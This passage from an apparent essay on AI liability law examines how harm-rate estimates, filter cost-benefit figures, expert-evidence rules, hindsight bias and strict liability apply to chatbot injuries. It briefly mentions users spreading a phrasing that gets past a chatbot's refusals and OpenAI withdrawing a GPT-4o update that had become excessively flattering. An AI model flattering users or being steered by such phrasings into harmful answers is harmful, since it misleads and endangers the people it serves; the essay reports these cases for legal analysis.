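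The burden includes any usefulness lost because of the filter. If the filter wrongly blocks one conversation in 10,000, that is 100,000 a year. At a loss of $30 each, they add $3 million to the cost, and the filter only breaks even.

A risk of one in 10 million per conversation can still justify the filter, because the filter's cost per conversation is also small. Spread over a billion conversations, the $5 million saving is 0.5 cents per conversation and the $2 million cost is 0.2 cents, so the filter still saves two and a half times what it costs.

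Scale changes the result only if part of the cost is fixed. The table compares a filter that costs $2 million however much people use it with one that costs 0.2 cents per conversation:

| Conversations a year | Harm prevented | Cost of fixed-price filter | Cost of per-use filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $50,000 | $2 million | $20,000 |
| 100 million | $500,000 | $2 million | $200,000 |
| 400 million | $2 million | $2 million | $800,000 |
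| 1 billion | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 10 billion | $50 million | $2 million | $20 million |

The per-use filter is worth buying for a developer of any size, but the fixed-price one only for a developer with more than 400 million conversations a year. A small developer could reasonably leave out a fixed-price filter that a large one must have, even though each of their users faces the same risk. If another company sells that filter as a service, the small developer can no longer justify leaving it out because of the fixed price.

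### When the estimate is uncertain

In these calculations, the filter breaks even at 40 harmful outputs a year. Suppose the developer estimated the population harm rate from 30 million sampled conversations and found three harmful outputs. The best estimate is one in 10 million, but the 95% interval is wide:

| Point in the interval | Harmful outputs a year | Harm the filter prevents | Is the $2 million filter required? |
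|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 21 | $1.0 million | No |
| Best estimate | 100 | $5.0 million | Yes |
| Upper end | 292 | $14.6 million | Yes |

A larger sample would settle the question. Ten harmful outputs in 100 million conversations would give an interval of 48 to 184 a year, which is entirely above the break-even point. Finding no harmful outputs in 10,000 conversations is consistent with up to 300,000 a year, so the filter could prevent between $0 and $15 billion of harm.

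The injured woman can still win if the interval includes the break-even point, because she has to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities, not with 95% confidence. If every rate had seemed equally plausible before the test, then after three harmful outputs in 30 million there would be about a 97% chance that the true rate is above the break-even point. The developer could dispute that starting assumption, but would need a good reason to have expected a much lower rate.

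The other inputs may be more uncertain than the harm rate. If one harmful output in 1,000 injures somebody, instead of one in 100, the filter saves $500,000 and the formula no longer requires it. More samples from the model won't help estimate that fraction, because it depends on what people do with the outputs.

Underestimates and overestimates also hurt different people. Suppose the true number of harmful outputs is 100 a year but the developer estimates 20. It expects the filter to prevent only $1 million of harm, so it saves $2 million by not using the filter, and users and others suffer $5 million of injuries that the filter would have prevented. If the true number is 20 and the estimate is 100, the developer spends $2 million to prevent $1 million of harm, and may pass on the cost through higher prices. In court, an underestimate can leave an injured person without compensation, and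 an overestimate can make a developer pay for an injury even though it took reasonable care.

Importance sampling and splitting can miss whole kinds of harmful answer, so their errors tend to help the developer. Red-team success rates and unchecked flags from a judge model usually exaggerate the harm, which helps the plaintiff. Each side therefore has an incentive to choose a method that favors it. An estimate is more persuasive when the method's usual errors would hurt the side offering it.

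### Getting the estimate before a jury

In an American federal court, the jury hears an expert's estimate only if the judge admits it under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule, as reproduced in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, requires the side offering the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that a 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard because many courts had treated these requirements as affecting how much weight testimony deserved, rather than whether to admit it.

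The modern rule developed from three Supreme Court decisions of the 1990s, as the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* recounts. The first, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), lists things for a judge to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for using it
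- whether the relevant experts generally accept it

No single factor decides the matter, so a new method can be admissible before most experts have adopted it.

Repeated sampling should usually pass Rule 702 because statisticians have long accepted the binomial interval and the sampling error is easy to calculate. In the blood-thinner case, the decision that an answer was dangerous is easier to challenge. The expert should have doctors label a random set of answers without seeing the judge model's labels, and report how often the doctors and the model disagree. JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended* quotes the committee's advice that forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty if their method is subjective. It infers that they should disclose their error rate, which seems a sensible rule for judging chatbot answers too.

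Estimates from importance sampling are admissible in some cases but doubtful in others. Angell and colleagues published their version of the method at a major machine-learning conference, and their comparison with direct sampling supports an estimate near 1 in 1,000 but not an estimate of 5 in a trillion. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. Estimates from splitting could be excluded for the same reason.

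Forecasts have known error rates, but those rates can be high. Jones and colleagues' extreme-value forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average in their main experiments, which would give an opposing lawyer ample grounds to challenge them. Deployment simulation has a better record. Across 60 comparisons, the rates that Williams and colleagues predicted correlated at 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale. But they tested OpenAI's own products and relatively common failures, so an expert would have to justify using the method for another company's chatbot or a much rarer harm.

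A reliable estimate must also fit the question in dispute. If the expert presents a red team's success rate as the rate among ordinary patients, the judge should exclude that part of the testimony.

Careless preparation can make a court doubt even a sound calculation. In the lyrics case, Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format a citation in their statistical expert's declaration, and Claude produced the wrong title and authors for a real article. The judge struck the paragraph containing the citation and said that the error undermined the declaration's credibility. The article did support the expert. As quoted in *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), it recommends relative margins of error of 10% to 50% for rare events, because narrower margins usually need impractically large samples.

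Rule 702 also covers an expert's reliance on AI, including a judge model. It is less clear what happens when a party offers AI output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to that output. Furman's committee has redrafted the proposal so that the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above Furman's sent the proposal back for more study in June 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now close to shelving the project.

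State courts have their own rules of evidence. The epilepsy and embolism suits are both in California's state courts, where judges also check an expert's reasoning but require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted. A federal judge might therefore admit an importance-sampling estimate that a California state judge would exclude.

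## Where do probability estimates and legal tests fail to fit?

A probability estimate can be accurate and admissible without settling whether the harm was foreseeable. The difficulty comes partly from choosing which event and unit of risk to measure, and partly from what people do with a chatbot's answers and how judges and jurors reason about numbers.

### One stroke, four probabilities

Suppose the woman who had a stroke after stopping her blood thinner proves everything that her expert measured. Her injury still has no single probability:

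| Description of the event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gives somebody bad medical advice this year | Practically 100% |
| It gives somebody a dangerous answer about stopping a blood thinner this year | 99.995% |
| It gives a dangerous answer to this woman's last message | 4 in 10,000 |
| It gives her this answer, word for word | About 1 in 10^30 |

The word-for-word figure assumes an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half.

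All four figures can be right, and more sampling would not show which one matters. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to stress the particular chain of events, and each side will find a figure that fits its description.

One way to choose a description of the harmful output is to start from the precaution the developer could have taken. If a single check on medication advice would have caught all the dangerous blood-thinner answers, the differences between those answers don't matter in deciding whether the developer should have had the check. This approach fits the American rule that limits liability to the risks that made the conduct negligent. But it won't always produce a single description, because the developer could have taken a broad precaution or a narrow one.

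A developer's pre-release list of harms, such as the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked in its deployment simulation, would also help because nobody could have chosen its categories to suit a later lawsuit. But a developer that expected courts to use its list might define the categories narrowly.

### Per answer, per person or per year

At the example chatbot's rate of one harmful output per 10 million conversations, a user who has 300 conversations a year faces a yearly risk of about one in 33,000, and the developer can expect 100 harmful outputs a year. A developer's lawyer will quote the risk per conversation, while an injured person's lawyer will quote the yearly total.

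Some users may also face a much higher risk than the average suggests. If each user has 300 conversations, the chatbot has about 3.3 million users. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a mental health crisis, and these 3,300 people receive half of the harmful outputs. Each of them then has about a one in 67 chance of receiving one during the year, compared with about one in 67,000 for everyone else.

Negligence law usually judges a decision, such as releasing the chatbot without a filter. That decision exposes every user until a filter is added, so the yearly total across users suits the question of breach, provided the filter's cost is counted over the same year. Whether the developer should have warned or protected people in crisis depends more on the risk to each of them. An expert should therefore give both figures.

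### What readers do with an answer

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. A judge model could review every lesson and flag none of them, so the measured harm rate would be zero even though the lessons made the theft possible. A judge model can also flag a plainly dangerous answer that causes no harm because the reader ignores it. Some readers may act on an answer only years later, after the developer has withdrawn the model.

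The filter calculation assumed that one harmful output in 100 injures somebody, which would be hard to check. If the developer traced all 100 people who received a harmful output in one year and found no injuries, the injury rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The chance of finding no injuries is 37% if the true rate is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%. A year of follow-up could barely distinguish these two rates, although the filter is worth buying only at the higher one.

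Courts can close part of this gap after an injury. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung condition after a hospital prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency to help people who sue AI developers. The inference connects one careless act to one injury, but doesn't show how many injuries the developer should have expected. Jurors would have to judge that without a reliable estimate, as they do for many other products.

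### Users who adapt

A harm rate assumes a stable population of prompts, but people learn from each other. The example chatbot has about 19 million conversations and gives about two harmful answers a week. Suppose somebody publishes a phrasing that gets past its refusals 10% of the time, and people start using it in one conversation in 100,000. The phrasing alone would produce about 19 harmful answers a week. The estimate from before release may have been accurate for the prompts people were sending then.

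New uses cause the same problem more slowly. A company might connect the chatbot to a pharmacy's ordering system, where it could order a wrong dose without a person acting on its answer. Logs from before the connection would not record how often this happens.

The developer could have predicted that somebody would find a phrasing that produces harmful answers, though not which phrasing. A court could therefore examine how quickly the developer noticed and responded, which is easier to measure than the distribution of future inputs. At 19 harmful answers a week, a developer allows about three if it blocks the phrasing after one day and 76 if it takes four weeks.

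### Harms that nobody was measuring

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that no evaluation before release had specifically tracked this behaviour, although some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. A judge model that checks for weapons instructions can mark a million flattering answers as safe, and the confidence interval around its result would not reveal the flattery.

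Developers can keep a random sample of old answers and rescore it whenever someone identifies a new harm. That would show how often the model was already misbehaving, but not that anyone had reason at the time to look for it. The testers' unease is better evidence of that than a rate calculated afterwards.

### A known failure looks obvious

After an accident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known events, such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when Fischhoff told them to answer as if they didn't know it.

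In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested how hindsight bias affects judgments of negligence. They asked one group whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter thought a flood likely enough to justify it. They told another group that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had happened, and a majority called the city negligent. Instructions meant to counteract the bias made no significant difference.

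Judges also show hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich described a lawsuit to federal magistrate judges, told them how an appeal had ended, and asked which result had been most likely. The judges tended to choose the result they had been told. However, a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found a fairly modest average effect, so the flood experiment may overstate the bias in a typical trial.

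People may also judge a harm more foreseeable when the victim is vulnerable, such as a child, according to research cited in Rane's undated draft article *The Foreseeability Paradox*. This could affect the many chatbot suits over the deaths of teenagers.

A replay protects against part of the bias. Four dangerous answers in 10,000 remain four whether or not the person counting knows about the stroke. But the expert chose to test blood thinners because of the stroke, and the count doesn't correct for that choice.

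The expert could run a blind test by giving several testers only the documents and budget that the developer had before release, letting them design their own tests, and counting how many testers would have caught the problem. If two out of ten succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 2.5% to 56%, so a useful answer would need more testers. The testers would also have to ignore anything they had learned since the release about how chatbots fail.

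American courts already try to limit hindsight. Abungu notes that they focus on what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also stops an injured person from using a later fix to prove negligence. If the developer added a check on medication advice the week after the stroke, that alone could not show it had been careless before.

### The blue bus

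In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver in Massachusetts swerved to avoid a bus at night and hit a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus, but Rapid Transit ran the only licensed bus route on that street. The state's highest court held that she couldn't win on this evidence, even if the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her.

In the Blue Bus problem, a puzzle scholars based on a legal case, a blue bus injures somebody, and one company runs 80% of the blue buses in town. A civil claim needs only a probability above 50%, yet most people hesitate to hold the company liable. In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992), Gary Wells found that people were much more willing to hold it liable when the evidence was instead a witness who identified the company's bus and was right 80% of the time. One explanation is that the company's share of buses would be the same whichever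 bus caused the accident, whereas the witness would probably have said something different if another company's bus had caused it.

Chatbot logs usually show whose model gave an answer. But Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack could struggle to prove which model the attackers used if its developer had published its parameters for anyone to run. Each developer's market share might be the only evidence, as with the buses. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. Courts have treated this as an exception, so victims of a cyberattack couldn't count on it.

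Bare statistics matter more often when the injured person has to prove that a missing precaution would have prevented the harm. The $2 million filter halves the harm rate, so the figures alone give a 50% chance that it would have stopped the answer about the blood thinner, just short of "more likely than not". If courts relied only on this average, none of the 100 people who receive a harmful output each year could prove that the filter would have helped them, although it would have protected 50 of them. The expert can avoid this problem by taking the actual answer from the log and checking whether the filter blocks it.

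No such check exists for a precaution that changes the model itself. Suppose better training would have cut the probability of a harmful answer to the woman's prompt from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The retrained model would then have had a 99.99% chance of giving her a safe answer. But if the old model had answered a second time, it would have had a 99.96% chance. By this reasoning, a different random seed would have been almost as likely as better training to prevent the stroke.

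*Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899) suggests why that reasoning is wrong. A tree fell on a speeding tram, and the borough blamed the driver's speed. A slower tram would not have been under the tree at that moment, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected the argument because speeding doesn't make a tree more likely to fall on a tram. A new random seed is irrelevant for the same reason, since it doesn't change the risk. The training would have removed three-quarters of the risk, so 75% is the better estimate of the chance that it would have prevented this stroke. Some courts may still want more than a statistic.

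Courts are more comfortable with statistics when they decide breach, meaning whether a company was careful enough. Ramakrishnan points out that in cases about car design, courts consider the fatality rate of the whole product line. A population harm rate is the same kind of evidence, so the Blue Bus problem should cause less trouble for breach than for causation.

### Proposals to loosen foreseeability

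Several scholars would have the law specify which event must have been foreseeable. According to Abungu, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Weil would apply this rule when deciding proximate cause. Maarten Herbosch similarly argues that foreseeing the category of harm should be enough, and thinks negligence law needs only targeted changes. Under either approach, the woman could rely on the near-certainty that the chatbot would give somebody dangerous medical advice.

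Matthew van der Merwe and co-authors, cited by Abungu, think it is unclear how courts will decide whether an injury was unforeseeable. Abungu adds that two courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident. A developer can't easily plan its testing around a rule whose level of detail may vary between courts.

Abungu would change the duty stage, where a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. In his example, an autonomous agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts, the developer could argue that nobody would have predicted this error. Under Abungu's proposal, the fact that the agent's malfunction injured somebody would be enough to establish a duty. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, where judges presume a duty but can reject it for policy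 reasons, he would limit those reasons to extraordinary ones, such as national security. The tests for breach and proximate cause would not change, so the jury would still have to choose how to describe the event.

Abungu's argument that developers choose unpredictable designs is partly persuasive for rare outputs. Developers choose to sample answers at random, and they choose the temperature. But some failures remain at temperature zero, and the more transparent designs he mentions, such as decision trees, couldn't do a chatbot's work.

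Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object more generally to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that nobody can take precautions against a harm they cannot anticipate, so liability for it may not make anyone safer. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that the change might encourage developers to build more transparent systems. His proposal covers only personal injury caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight. A court would have to extend it to cover an ordinary chatbot that answers a medical question.

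Rane wants a unified treatment in which regulators and courts both build on foreseeability. She argues that people expect a system that writes like a human to fail like one, but that it fails differently. In one of her examples, an image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained it. Ordinary users therefore can't be expected to foresee an AI system's failures. Developers could foresee many of them by testing, but they have little incentive to test.

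Rane proposes that regulators require tests and publish the results, which courts would use to decide who could have foreseen the harm. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously hurt someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions, for example with independent tests on a representative sample of actual uses.

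This would give developers a reason to measure harm rates and would put the burden of proof on the side with the best data. However, developers have no actual uses to sample before release, and users will change their behaviour afterwards. Rane also wants developers to publish the "full scope of model behavior", which no finite test can reveal. Her claim that the main developers publish no results of such testing is too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety evaluations.

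### Paying without proof of carelessness

Strict liability would remove much of the argument about what a careful developer should have foreseen. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for the injuries these cause even if they took reasonable precautions. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* lists other supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, which has called for strict liability for harms from high-risk and general-purpose AI.

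Foreseeability would still matter in deciding which activities are subject to strict liability. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that training frontier models is not in common usage because it takes enormous computing power. If so, the remaining question is whether the risk is large enough. The example chatbot, with about one injury a year from a billion conversations, would probably not qualify on that record alone. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might qualify, so a court would need an estimate of its tail risk.

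Weil also wants people to be able to sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). His proposed punitive damages are meant to make developers pay for risks so large that no company could compensate the victims if the worst happened. Suppose a release has a one in a million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 million, and a one in 1,000 chance of a near miss. Charging the developer $1 billion after a near miss would make it bear that expected loss in advance. But if the estimate of the catastrophic risk were ten times too low, the damages would be too.

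Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. Strict liability would make a developer pay when a criminal misuses code, while other people gain most of the value of its honest uses. The developer would have reason to block too much. Weil has proposed subsidizing the benefits, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could target the subsidies precisely enough.

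Bankruptcy provides another argument. Ramakrishnan describes a developer worth $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of damage. With no precautions, the risk is 2%. The table adds the cost of each safety programme to the developer's own expected loss, which can't exceed what it owns:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total | Expected harm to everyone |
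|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the developer, although the comprehensive one would be far better for everyone else. A negligence rule would give the developer a better incentive if courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. In this example, negligence therefore improves the incentive only when the required care is fairly cheap.

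Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about failures that nobody knows how to prevent. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argued in a 2026 manuscript that developers can't be found negligent for these failures, because there is no reasonable precaution they should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high, much as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers had instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI did argue that it couldn't have known what the Florida State University gunman planned, but that argument concerns a user's intentions, not the model's behaviour.

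Ramakrishnan's proposed reform would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. The inference makes sense for a failure that careful developers almost never produce, but it is weak for a rare output at large scale. A careful developer with 100 harmful outputs a year and a careless one with 1,000 will both almost certainly hurt somebody eventually, so a single injury barely distinguishes them. The inference would be much stronger if a replay showed that the model gave the dangerous answer 30% of the time. Shifting the burden of proof could still be useful, because the developer would then have a reason to disclose its harm rates.

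Others think courts should not expand liability yet. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that judges lack the technical knowledge to set standards while safety practices are still changing. He also argues that different rules in each state would burden small companies most, and that firms might produce paperwork instead of improving safety. The seven mismatches give his point about expertise some support, since a judge could easily confuse a red team's success rate with a harm rate. But courts have to decide the cases that injured people bring, and refusing to widen liability leaves victims with more of the losses.

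Frazier wanted Congress to prevent a patchwork of state laws while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many of them. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that this would replace emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July 2025. California has since barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable.
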